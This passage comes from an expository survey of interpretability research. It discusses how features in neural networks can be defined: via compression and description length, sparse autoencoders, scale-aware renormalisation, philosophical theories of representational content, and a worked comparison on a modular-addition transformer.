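The first code wastes bits by allowing for impossible pictures, such as one that is both red and blue. Ayonrinde and colleagues use the second code for separate latents. Since they leave out the dictionary, this code would favour nine vectors for any number of pictures. The third code uses the rule that every picture has one colour and one shape, so the nine vectors never save enough bits to offset their larger dictionary.

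The number of features therefore depends on the code and, under the first two codes, on how many pictures the researcher collects. Under the first code, the researcher would find six features with 3,000 pictures and nine with 4,000, even though the network had not changed.

The features a network relies on can also change with the amount of data used to train it. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) calculates which type of feature gives the shortest description of a dataset as the dataset grows, and compares this with the features that trained networks rely on. The networks also shift from one type to another, but gradually, whereas the calculation predicts sudden switches. Because this result is about training data, it does not explain why the features of a finished network should depend on how many activations someone records afterwards.

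Even researchers who make their own data can disagree about the true features. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested a smaller version of the example with two sets of two features. A toy network compressed the features into two dimensions, and sparse autoencoders trained on the result mostly learned the pairs. This often happened even when 75% of the inputs contained only one feature.

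In the first dataset, however, both features in a pair always had the same strength, so every input lay along one of four fixed directions, one for each pair. In the discussion of *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, one author accepted a reader's criticism that the dataset's true features were not the ones the team had intended. The inputs with single features avoid this objection because they make the separate features useful on their own.

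### From memorised examples to computational primitives

The pictures also allow a third description, with a separate entry for every picture. The three descriptions form a range:

- At one end is memorisation, with one entry per picture.
- In the middle are classes of cases, such as "blue square".
- At the other end are computational primitives, the variables that the network actually calculates with. In Smith's example, these are colour and shape.

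If a network has memorised a celebrity's date of birth, there may be no rule to find, and an entry for that one fact is the right description. When there are few possible inputs, checking them all is conclusive.

Software testers often divide inputs into groups that a program should treat alike, then test examples from each group. Similarly, if a network treats the pictures within each of nine classes, such as blue squares, nearly alike, a researcher can check nine cases instead of thousands of pictures, whether or not the network calculates with nine variables.

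Primitives are most useful for predicting new situations. If the researcher's collection contained no blue squares, the description that lists combinations would have no entry for them. The description with separate colours and shapes would predict their activation by adding the vectors for "blue" and "square". It would also predict that changing "blue" to "red" has a similar effect for every shape.

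Smith is wary of ever longer catalogues of features and compares them to the numbering scheme of Funes, a man with a perfect memory in a story by Jorge Luis Borges. Funes gives every number its own name and can't see why this defeats the purpose of a number system. The comparison works well against listing combinations when the network uses a rule, but less well for facts the network has memorised.

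### Activations, weights or behaviour?

Researchers also have to decide what to compress. They use sparse autoencoders to look for short descriptions of activations. Fel and colleagues do the same with dictionaries made of blocks of several directions instead of single directions. Their description length includes which blocks are active, the values within each block, the remaining error, and a share of the dictionary.

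To decide how much error to allow, they degraded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model from Meta. The model classified images and outlined objects almost as well until about 20% of the variation was gone, but its depth estimates got worse beyond about 10%. At these levels of error, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions, and the best block size was usually two to four dimensions. Even blocks allowed 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

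The comparison could have favored single directions, so the result is evidence that many features in DINOv3 have several dimensions. But the result also depends partly on the choice of code. Naming 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while naming 30 directions out of 3,000 takes about 239 if every combination is allowed. If certain directions usually occur together, a better code for single directions could reduce this difference.

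Parameter decomposition instead looks for a short description of the weights that matter for each input. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this too as a proxy for what they ultimately want, which is a short description of the steps that turn an input into an output. A piece of the weights with a short description may still do something complicated when its output passes through the network's nonlinear functions.

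Bushnaq and colleagues show that matching a network's behaviour is not enough, even though behaviour is what people care about. For every input in a dataset, one could invent a separate set of weights that gives the right output and declare it the only piece needed for that input. The pieces would amount to a giant lookup table, made without looking inside the network. Counting the bits for all the pieces would penalise the table for its length, but it would not determine whether a network that adds three numbers starts with *a* + *b* or *b* + *c*, because both accounts are equally short.

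Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanations that only reproduce a model's outputs from those whose steps also match the model's internal steps. Compression can help researchers choose between explanations of the second kind, but they need interventions to find out whether an explanation's steps match the model's.

### Features at different scales

How much error a description may contain also affects which features appear in it. A reader of *Interpretability as Compression* asked whether one autoencoder might be better for rough descriptions and another for precise ones, which could reveal a hierarchy of features. One of the authors replied that they would prefer a single autoencoder, perhaps with a hierarchy built in, but had not tested this rigorously.

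Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose making scale part of the definition of a feature, borrowing the idea of renormalisation from physics. To describe a magnet, for example, physicists can replace each block of neighbouring atoms with a single average, adjust the equations to fit the new blocks, and repeat. They call a detail of the original description irrelevant if it matters less after each step, and relevant if it continues to affect the behaviour of the whole magnet.

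On this view, a feature can be relevant at one scale and irrelevant at another. If a latent for scientists splits into latents for Einstein and Turing in a larger dictionary, neither dictionary's list of features is correct in every context. In the colours and shapes example, someone who only wants to predict whether the network will call a picture red can ignore shape. Stating the colour takes 1.58 bits per picture, instead of 3.17 for both properties.

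The choice is still not arbitrary, because training also limits the detail that a network can represent. Greenspan and colleagues call this limit an implicit cut-off and contrast it with the explicit cut-offs that researchers impose, such as the size of a dictionary. A good explicit cut-off is no finer than the implicit one. If the network never learned to distinguish two scientists, a dictionary that separates them describes a distinction that the network does not represent.

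They also want a guarantee that changes to the details the description leaves out cannot alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. This could help with safety, since researchers would not need a complete list of the finest features. Description length alone does not provide this guarantee, because a detail that takes few bits to describe, or occurs very rarely, may still have a large effect.

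So far this is a research agenda. Atoms in a magnet have distances between them, but a network has no obvious equivalent. Greenspan and colleagues suggest several candidates, including the length of text over which something stays constant and the amount of variation along a direction. They do not expect one scale to suit every purpose and do not claim that networks meet the strict conditions under which renormalisation works in physics.

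Bushnaq and colleagues suggest, more modestly, that a future method could estimate how much accuracy would be lost by leaving out each piece of the weights, instead of labelling it necessary or unnecessary. The same decomposition could then give a short, rough description or a longer, more accurate one.

### Does the choice of code matter in the end?

A defender of compression could appeal to the invariance theorem. Let *K*ᵤ(*x*) be the length of the shortest program that produces the data *x* in a programming language *U*. For any two general-purpose languages *U* and *V*, there is a constant *c* such that, for all *x*,

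|*K*ᵤ(*x*) − *K*ᵥ(*x*)| ≤ *c*.

This is because one can write an interpreter for either language in the other, and a program in one language will run in the other with the interpreter placed in front of it. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives LISP and Python as an example and notes that the constant may be large but becomes irrelevant for long enough data.

The theorem does not apply to the codes in the table because they are not general-purpose languages. Encoding a choice of any two of six vectors takes about 0.74 bits more per picture than encoding a choice of one colour and one shape, so the total difference grows with the number of pictures. In a general-purpose language, someone could state the rule about colours and shapes once and then use the shorter code, which is a good reason to prefer codes that can express such rules.

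But the theorem only limits the difference in length, and that limit may be too large to settle which features to choose. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Andrey Kolmogorov, one of the theorem's discoverers, expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A difference of a few hundred bits would not reverse the 2,400-bit gap between the two dictionaries, but a difference of several thousand could. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a language is reasonable. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to take any piece of data and build a language in which it has a very short program.

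The shortest description may also contain features that nobody intended. If every picture has exactly one colour and one shape at fixed strengths, five vectors are enough, which saves another 800 bits compared with six. One vector represents a red circle, two change red to blue or green, and two change the circle to a square or triangle. But any of the nine combinations could be the starting point, so there are at least nine equally short descriptions with different vectors. None of them has a separate vector for "red", and compression alone gives no reason to prefer one over another.

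A better defence is to choose several reasonable codes in advance and trust only the conclusions that hold under all of them. Fel and colleagues took a step in this direction by comparing three types of block dictionary at two levels of error. Blocks gave shorter descriptions each time.

### Applying the three tests

Compression gives researchers a clear way to compare candidate dictionaries. Once they have fixed the data, the coding scheme, the acceptable error and what they want to describe, they can count the bits each dictionary needs. This identifies the best candidate, but no general procedure can compute the shortest possible description. Ayonrinde and colleagues use the procedure to choose between explanations, not to define features.

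Researchers can count bits without knowing the features, so the definition is not circular. But they risk building the answer into the code. The code that always favours six vectors does so because its designer had already divided the pictures into colours and shapes.

Researchers can test the claims that a network's activations have a shortest description at some intermediate level of detail and that this description uses blocks instead of single directions. Neither claim implies that the network computes with the parts of that description. To test that, researchers can change one part, such as "blue", and check whether the output changes as the description predicts for every shape.

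## What makes a feature represent one thing rather than another?

When researchers label a feature "blue", they assume that it represents blue rather than the sky and water that contained most of the blue in their photographs. Philosophers have long discussed this uncertainty, often using the frog as an example. Some fibres in a frog's optic nerve fire for small dark moving objects. In a pond, most of these objects are flies, which are food, so the firing might represent a fly, food, or just a small dark moving object.

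When an experimenter moves a pellet past a frog and the frog snaps at it, the signal that triggered the snap was false if it represents flies or food, but true if it represents small dark moving things. A theory of content explains what the signal represents and why. Williams and colleagues ask the same question about AI models, such as what makes a vector represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things.

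### The disjunction problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor called one form of this difficulty the disjunction problem. Suppose horses usually cause some mental state, but cows on dark nights cause it too. The natural interpretation is that the state represents horses and the cows cause errors. But it could instead represent "a horse, or a cow on a dark night", in which case the cows cause no errors.

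The neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and the fronts of cars poses the same problem. It might represent two things, or one odd thing ("cat or car"), or only cats, in which case every response to a car is an error. In an invented set of 100 photographs, 10 show cats, 10 show cars and 80 show other things. The neuron fires for nine of the cats, eight of the cars and one dog. The last column gives the mutual information, which is how much the neuron's activity reduces uncertainty about whether the content is present.

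| Proposed content | False alarms | Misses | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9 | 1 | 0.21 bits |
| Car | 10 | 2 | 0.15 bits |
| Cat or car | 1 | 3 | 0.48 bits |
| Whatever makes it fire | 0 | 0 | 0.68 bits |

If we chose the content with the fewest errors, or the most information, we would always choose the last row, where error is impossible.

One reply is that the neuron is the wrong unit to assign content to. If the layer stores "cat" along a direction that mixes many neurons, this neuron has no content of its own, so its response to a car isn't an error. But directions raise the same problem. In the toy model with five features arranged in a pentagon, the strongest output could be for a feature that was absent. That output was clearly wrong only because the experimenters had specified that it should be zero. An ordinary network needs some other standard of correctness.

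### Information

In his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Fred Dretske tried to explain content in terms of information. On his account, a signal carries the information that a cat is present only if it raises the probability of a cat to 1. When the invented neuron fires, the probability of a cat is 9/18, or 0.5, and the probability of a cat or a car is 17/18, or about 0.94. Both are below 1, so the neuron carries neither piece of information.

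*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that information in this sense is factive, meaning that a state can't carry the information that a cat is present when there is no cat. If representing something were just carrying information about it, misrepresentation would be impossible. Dretske avoided this by proposing that a state represents what it carried information about while the animal was learning to use it, so later signals can be false.

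Fodor objected that animals have no clear point at which learning stops. Neural networks often do, because training ends. But the training photographs included both cats and cars, so looking at the learning period can at best show that the cat-and-car neuron represents "cat or car", rather than just one of the two.

Fodor instead proposed that when two things cause the same state, one is an error if it causes the state only because the other does, and not the reverse. Cows on dark nights cause the horse state only because horses do, but horses would still cause it if cows did not. If separate weights make the neuron respond to whiskers and to shiny car fronts, neither response depends on the other, so neither would be an error.

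Researchers who use probes usually rely on a weaker notion of information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, requires only that the mutual information between a state and a property be above zero. Every row of the table meets this requirement. Yetman therefore adds that the system must be able to exploit the information, that doing so must enable robust behaviour related to the property, and that the state must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The last two conditions exclude many accidental correlations, but they don't determine whether a state represents cats or cars, because a classifier behaves in ways related to both.

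### Biological function and training

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander explain what a state represents by the function it acquired through natural selection. A signal can fail to perform its function and still have it, just as a heart that fails to pump blood still has the function of pumping it.

Millikan and Neander disagree about which system's function determines what the frog's visual signal represents. Millikan looks at the systems that use the signal. It benefited the frog's tongue and stomach in the past because it led them to food, so it represents food, and it is in error when a pellet triggers it. Neander looks at the system that produces the signal. Evolution shaped the frog's visual system to respond to small dark moving things, so the signal represents those, and it is accurate when a pellet triggers it.

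An adversarial image is a network's equivalent of the pellet. Suppose a tiny change to a picture of a dog makes a cat neuron fire. On Neander's approach, the neuron may have responded correctly, because training shaped it to respond to the pattern that the change added. On Millikan's approach, the neuron misrepresented the picture, because later neurons can use its signal successfully only when the picture shows a cat.

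In these examples, training takes the place of evolution. It adjusted InceptionV1's weights to reduce errors on labelled photographs. If responding to cats helped the network label cats correctly and responding to cars helped it label cars correctly, training favoured both responses. On Neander's approach, neither response is a malfunction. On Millikan's, what the signal represents may depend on its consumer. If one later neuron uses the signal to detect cats and another uses it to detect cars, then when the photograph shows a car, the signal is false for the first neuron and true for the second.

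Training also leaves it uncertain what a feature represents. The network was rewarded for matching labels, so if people had labelled a china cat "cat", classifying it as a cat would have counted as a success. On a strict reading of this history, the feature might represent "what the labellers call a cat".

For language models, the answer may vary with the stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token. Many models are then fine-tuned, often using people's ratings of their answers. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but most people haven't heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" succeeds if its task is to predict text, but fails if its task is to be right about the world. Williams argues that pretraining alone gives a model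 the first task, while fine-tuning on people's ratings can give it the second.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider fine-tuning the clearest case. A state that survives because it helps the model give true answers has been selected for carrying information about the world. They suggest more tentatively that text prediction may sometimes be enough, for example when a model has to track the board to predict legal moves in a game. They also warn that what a model represents may not match human concepts at all, because its history is so different from ours. If so, "cat" and "cat or car" may both be wrong descriptions of the neuron.

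### Structural correspondence

Other theories compare representations to maps. A map of a railway represents the stations partly because the relations between the dots match relations between the stations. More formally, suppose *f* assigns each vehicle to a thing in the world. The assignment preserves structure if, for any two vehicles *x*₁ and *x*₂,

*R*(*x*₁, *x*₂) holds exactly when *R′*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)) holds,

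where *R* is a relation between vehicles, such as being close in activation space, and *R′* is a relation between things, such as being similar in colour.

Robert Cummins developed a theory of this kind, as did Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie. Cummins explained error as a mismatch between what a representation depicts and what the system applies it to. For example, someone who uses an accurate map of Paris to navigate London is making an error.

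A single neuron's activity has little structure, so these theories are better suited to the whole pattern of activations in a layer. The cat-and-car neuron would then represent nothing by itself. It moves cats and cars closer together in activation space, which makes the layer a worse map of how similar they are unless other neurons compensate.

Structural correspondence is too common to determine content on its own. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) recalls the mathematician Max Newman's objection that if any relation is allowed, some relation will always make two structures match. The paper replies that a match is far from trivial once the relations are suitably restricted. That is true, but a non-trivial match can still be irrelevant. Williams imagines that distances in the activation space of a frog's neurons happen to match the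 distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, which have nothing to do with how the frog catches its food.

Work on language models has found many correspondences between their representations and things in the world. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) tested whether models group mentions of the same entity together. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, they scored about 0.9 when one name could refer to several entities and about 0.8 when one entity had several names. The paper interprets this as a close match between the structure of the models' representations and the structure of real entities. But the match alone doesn't show that the models use that structure.

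Mallory argues in *Representation in LLMs* that relations between vehicles represent something only if the system has operations that exploit those relations. Attention heads plausibly perform such operations, because the dot products they compute depend on how two vectors are related, and later steps can use the result.

One of Williams's two questions about use is whether later processing is sensitive to the relation. In an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, adding a vector taken from the step between "Poland" and "Warsaw" often moved a model from other countries towards their capitals, such as from "China" to "Beijing". The vector had no effect in 37% of cases, but the successes are evidence that the model uses some such relations.

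The other part is whether success depends on the match with the world or only with word statistics. The two are hard to distinguish because text reflects the world. For example, colour terms with similar meanings also occur in similar sentences. Williams proposes adjusting a layer's activations to match either real pairs of countries and capitals or the pairs that occur together most often in text. The two pairings might differ for Australia, which people may mention more often with Sydney than with Canberra. The adjustment that helps more indicates which match the model uses.

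Chen and colleagues came close to running this test in 2023. They moved two models' activations away from the correct coordinates for a city, and the models became much worse at naming its country. Williams rightly objects that the models had only been pretrained, so the team should have measured whether answers became less probable as text, not whether they were false. Williams also rightly notes that the team didn't compare geography with word statistics. Whether language models represent the world by structural correspondence therefore remains open.

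### Relations that serve a task

The philosopher Nicholas Shea combines these approaches. On his account, a representation stands in an exploitable relation to the world, which may be a correlation or a structural correspondence, and takes part in internal processes that help the system perform a task. An outcome counts as a task if the system produces it robustly and some stabilising process, such as evolution or learning, has favoured it. The frog's task is to catch flies, or perhaps nutritious objects, because catching them kept its ancestors alive.

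InceptionV1's task is to label photographs correctly. The neuron's correlation with cats helps explain the network's success on cats, and its correlation with cars does the same for cars. This suggests that the neuron has two contents, "cat" and "car", rather than the single content "cat or car".

Shea also requires a correlation to hold for a single reason, which seems to support this. The neuron responds to whiskers for one reason and to shiny car fronts for another. However, Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, treats success on new inputs as the sign that a correlation holds for a single reason. "Cat or car" passes that test, because the neuron will respond to new cats and new cars too. Shea's condition therefore rules out "cat or car" only if researchers also examine how the correlation arises.

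Yetman objects to tying representation to success, because someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but the map still represents Toronto. The example is less convincing for networks, because a printed map gets its content from the people who made it. A network's internal state has no such maker, so its role in past successes is one of the few things that could determine its content.

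### Harding's three criteria

Harding's aim is to turn ideas that many of these theories share into experiments. Her account has three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property:

- information: the activations carry information about the property;
- use: the system uses that information to perform its task;
- misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to represent the property incorrectly.

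To test for information, she trains a probe. The mutual information between a property *Z* and the activations *h* is

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*),

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is what remains once the activations are known. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than this remaining uncertainty. If a yes-or-no property starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and a probe has an expected loss of 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about it.

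To test whether the model uses information about a property, she changes the activations so that probes for that property become less certain, while probes for other properties stay almost the same. The model's output should then get worse in the way we would expect from losing that information. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the activations represent whether the subject is singular, removing that information might give each word 50%. A change to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were" would not count, because it affects tense.

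The test for misrepresentation reverses the procedure. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One explanation is that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation until probes classify the word as a noun, while preserving their other predictions, should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. Patching in an activation from another sentence is a poorer test, because it requires assuming that BERT represented the other sentence correctly.

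Nobody knows exactly how later layers read a property, so Harding uses several probes as stand-ins. The probes should be plausible, for example linear and no larger than necessary. Her conclusions therefore depend on the choice of probes and on which other properties the researcher thinks to control for.

She applies this standard to iterative null space projection, the method that Elazar and colleagues used to remove grammatical properties from BERT. Her first criticism is that it removes only what linear probes can find. A nonlinear probe can still recover the property, and later layers might too. Her second is that it can damage other properties. In an invented example, a layer stores number (singular or plural) along (1, 0) and tense along (0.6, 0.8):

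| Intervention | Activation | Number reading | Tense reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 3 | 5 |
| Iterative null space projection | (0, 4) | 0 | 3.2 |
| A change chosen to preserve tense | (0, 6.25) | 0 | 5 |

If the output changed after the projection, the cause could be number or tense. Harding suggests searching for changes like the one in the last row by penalising any effect on the probes for other properties. She still thinks the projection method provides useful rough evidence. When two properties are so closely correlated in the training data that no intervention can separate them, she thinks there may be no fact of the matter about which one the activations represent.

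For the cat-and-car neuron, Harding's tests could establish whether the network uses its information about cats, about cars or about both. They would not settle whether the neuron has two contents, "cat" and "car", or the single content "cat or car", and Harding acknowledges that her criteria offer little guidance on how to make content determinate. She also stipulates the network's task, whereas Williams prefers to derive it from the network's history, because a researcher who can choose the task can partly choose what counts as an error.

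*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives a simpler definition. Part of a model represents a concept if the part activates for instances of the concept, and if removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the concept's functional role in the model's predictions. For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network cannot solve ordinary addition problems without it.

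These conditions resemble information and use, but Freiesleben has no condition about misrepresentation and treats a part that activates for the wrong things as a less perfect representation of the concept. The cat-and-car neuron could represent "cat", "car" and "cat or car" at once if removing it impaired the network's handling of both. Freiesleben doubts that single neurons often meet the definition, because many activate only weakly with their supposed concepts and don't share those concepts' functional role.

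*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* adopts Freiesleben's definition as a working hypothesis. Under that definition, the latent that fires on the letters "coff" clearly doesn't represent coffee. It activates for coffee, but its effect on the word "coffin" doesn't match the role of the concept of coffee.

### From concepts to propositions

The concept "cat" is neither true nor false, so a neuron's firing at a photograph of a car can be an error only if it means a proposition, something like "there is a cat here".

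In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers need to find out which propositions a model represents, not just which concepts. If latents for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, a list of active concepts couldn't distinguish "Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France" from "Anna lives in Italy and Greg lives in France", because both contain the same concepts in a different order.

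Knowing which proposition a model represents is not enough to predict its behaviour. A model might represent "the bridge has collapsed" as something it believes, wants or is only supposing. Philosophers call believing, wanting and supposing propositional attitudes. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", in which one system would record another's most important propositional attitudes over time.

Feng and colleagues (2024) trained separate probes for names and countries, then another that detects which name goes with which country. The last probe relies on a subspace in which the vectors for a name and its country share values. Together, the probes can extract facts such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only the kinds of fact that the researchers chose beforehand.

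Sparse autoencoders are less restricted, since they return latents that researchers didn't specify in advance. But Chalmers points out that these latents may differ in kind. A latent that is active when a model is sycophantic may reflect a disposition, because a model can be sycophantic without using the concept of sycophancy. A latent for unsafe code might represent the proposition that some code is unsafe. No dictionary could have a latent for every proposition, so researchers also need to know how models combine concepts into propositions.

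### Is content only the interpreter's gloss?

A sceptic could say that researchers have a full causal explanation once they know which inputs make the neuron fire and how its firing affects the output. Whether to call its content "cat" or "cat or car" would then be a question of convenient labelling. Egan, for example, regards cognitive content as a gloss that theorists add to a computational theory. In a reply to critics, Shea reports Egan's objection that content explains nothing in Shea's account.

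Loose use of the word "representation" makes this view more attractive. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* describes William Ramsey's worry about the idea that a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. Under that idea, a frog's fly-detecting cells would represent prey, but so would the trigger of a Venus flytrap.

Chalmers accepts that an algorithm could in principle predict everything a model does, but argues that people might be unable to follow such an account, and that it could miss generalisations and the reasons for an action. Yetman makes a similar point about a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder by many routes. A physical explanation would differ for each route, whereas the explanation that the squirrel represents where the feeder is applies to all of them.

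These replies show that content is useful, which a sceptic can accept, since a good gloss is useful too. Harding's test for misrepresentation is a better reply. The claim that BERT has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb predicts which change to the activation will correct its answer. A causal account could describe the same change, but it would need some standard to identify it as a correction. The test shows that a claim about content can be checked and found wrong, so some labels are better than others, but it doesn't prove that content exists independently of interpreters.

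### Definitions that leave no room for error

Most of the definitions considered earlier were not designed to explain misrepresentation, and several make it impossible:

| A feature is... | Can its activity be wrong? |
|---|---|
| a concept people can name | Yes, if the label doesn't simply follow whatever makes the vehicle fire |
| a direction in activation space | No, because a direction alone has no content |
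| a latent of a sparse autoencoder | No, because training gives the latent a value but no meaning |
| a property to which a large enough network would give its own neuron | Perhaps in a smaller network, but not in the large one if that neuron's responses define the property |
| a structure that changes the output when someone changes it | No, because an effect is neither true nor false |
| a variable in the network's algorithm | Only if something besides the network's actual behaviour determines the algorithm |
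| a part of the shortest description of the activations | No, because the description can be inaccurate without the part being about anything |
| a state whose function is to carry information | Yes, because a state can fail to perform its function |

The strictest version of the algorithmic definition requires a variable to have the right value on every input. Suppose a network tracks whether to carry a 1, but gets this wrong for 27 + 64 and answers 81. Under the strict version, the network doesn't have the carry variable. It would be more natural to say that the network has the variable but gave it the wrong value, but that requires a standard for what the network was supposed to compute, such as the task it was trained on.

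## Do the definitions pick out the same things?

One way to find out is to apply all the definitions to a network that people understand almost completely, such as a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. Adding modulo 113 means subtracting 113 whenever the total reaches 113 or more, so 60 + 90 = 150 becomes 37. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how the network does this.

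### Addition on circles

The network has one attention layer and one MLP layer with 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually learned to answer the rest. It works in three steps:

1. It places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* is at the angle 2π*ka*/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle.
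2. The attention and MLP layers add the angles for *a* and *b*, using identities such as cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, the output stage takes the cosine of the difference between the angle for *a* + *b* and the angle for *c*. It then adds up the cosines from all the circles.

At the right answer, every cosine is 1, so they reinforce one another. At wrong answers, they partly cancel. The network relies on five frequencies. If all five had equal weight, some of the scores for 60 + 90 would be:

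| Possible answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Frequency 14 alone can hardly distinguish 37 from 45, but frequencies 35 and 52 count against 45.

The evidence for this account is unusually strong. The output stage uses almost nothing from the neurons except their activity along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that removing everything outside these directions halved the network's loss, while removing the directions themselves made the network do worse than guessing.

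### How the neurons multiply

The second step multiplies cosines and sines, but a neuron in this network only adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. Nanda and colleagues ran the network on every possible input and showed that the MLP layer's output fits the products, but they did not explain how the neurons produce them. A member of the team later guessed that the neurons use straight-line pieces to approximate squares, which can be combined into products because *xy* = (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4.

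Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found a different answer in a close relative of this network, which adds modulo 59 and has fixed attention. Let *θ* be the angle for *a* + *b* and *γ* the angle for *c*. Each neuron has its own phase *φ*, and its contribution to the score for *c* is roughly ReLU[cos(*θ*/2 + *φ*)] cos(*γ* + 2*φ*), apart from a factor that depends on *a* − *b*. The phases are spread around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

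∫ ReLU[cos(*θ*/2 + *φ*)] cos(*γ* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos(*θ* − *γ*), with *φ* running from −π to π.

Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under the curve. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, these areas added up to within 3–5% of the integral at each frequency. They also trained 150 other networks from different seeds, and the account held in most of them. Extending it to the network that adds modulo 113 is a reasonable extrapolation.

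Most neurons in these networks also have a weaker second frequency, double the main one. It helps the network get the right answer for pairs where the main frequency gives almost no signal, even though it looks like noise. Labelling each neuron with a single frequency would therefore leave out something the network uses.

### From one feature to 512

We can use Nanda and colleagues' results to work out roughly what each definition would count as a feature in the layer of 512 neurons, although they did not set out to compare definitions. The entries for directions and causal effects follow closely from their measurements. The other entries are inferences that treat the activations as if they depended only on the sum.

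| A feature is... | What would count | Number |
|---|---|---|
| a concept people can name | Each answer, such as "the sum is 37" | 113 |
| a direction in activation space | The cosine and sine for each frequency | 10 |
| a subspace that may have several dimensions | The plane of each circle, or all the planes together | 5 or 1 |
| a latent of a sparse autoencoder | Probably one latent for each answer | About 113 |
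| a property to which a large enough network would give its own neuron | Each frequency, if a group of neurons is enough | 5 or none |
| a structure that changes the output when someone changes it | Each frequency whose removal harms the answers | 5 |
| a variable in the network's algorithm | The sum, the five angles, or the height of every rectangle | 1, 5 or 512 |
| a part of the shortest description of the activations | Ten vectors or one for each answer, depending on the code | 10 or 113 |
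| a state whose function is to carry information | The state that stands for the sum | 1 |

The choice of these ten directions is not unique, because any other pair of perpendicular directions within each plane would work just as well. The same is true of the circles for days of the week.

Under the independence test that Engels and colleagues use, the five circles are one feature rather than five. Suppose one quantity takes a certain value for *m* of the 113 sums, and another takes a certain value for *n* of them. If the two quantities were independent, both values would occur together for *mn*/113 sums. This can't be a whole number, because 113 is prime and *m* and *n* are smaller than 113. So no two quantities that vary with the sum can be independent. Since all the circles are also always active, their ten dimensions form a single irreducible feature.

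A sparse autoencoder would probably not find the circles, because the network uses all five for every input. If each circle has a radius of 1, using one latent for each answer gives a sparsity penalty of √5, or about 2.24. Using separate latents for the positive and negative values of every cosine and sine would give a penalty of about 6.37 on average. Real activations also vary with *a* and *b* separately, so a wide enough dictionary could have a latent for each of the 12,769 pairs.

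Which features give the shortest description depends on the code. At 8 bits per number, ten vectors take 40,960 bits and 113 vectors take 462,848. But sending ten readings for each pair takes 80 bits, while picking one of 113 answers takes about 7. The 113 vectors therefore give the shorter description beyond about 5,800 pairs, unless the code can express the rule that places the sums on circles.

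The neurons do specialise, with a single frequency accounting for more than 85% of the variation in 433 of them. Of these, 44 share frequency 14. But no frequency has just one neuron, and the frequencies may not recur as "reliably" as Elhage and colleagues' definition requires. In Yip and colleagues' networks, they varied across the whole range from seed to seed. The number of frequencies also depends on the network's design. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that small transformers learned three to eight frequencies, while networks without attention learned all the possible ones, which would be 56 for modulus 113.

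The vectors for the input numbers contain a sixth frequency that later parts of the network hardly use, so the causal definition excludes it, although a probe would probably find it.

### Interpretability and steering

Nobody can make such a table for a large language model, but researchers can check whether the things that score well on one criterion also score well on another. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models, covering five types of autoencoder and six levels of sparsity. They gave each autoencoder two scores:

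- For interpretability, they used automated labelling and tested the labels on new passages.
- For steering, a judge model rated each of the steered model's answers from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent, and the team combined the three ratings.

The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the autoencoders' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298. This means that the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest autoencoders and close to zero or slightly negative among the least sparse.

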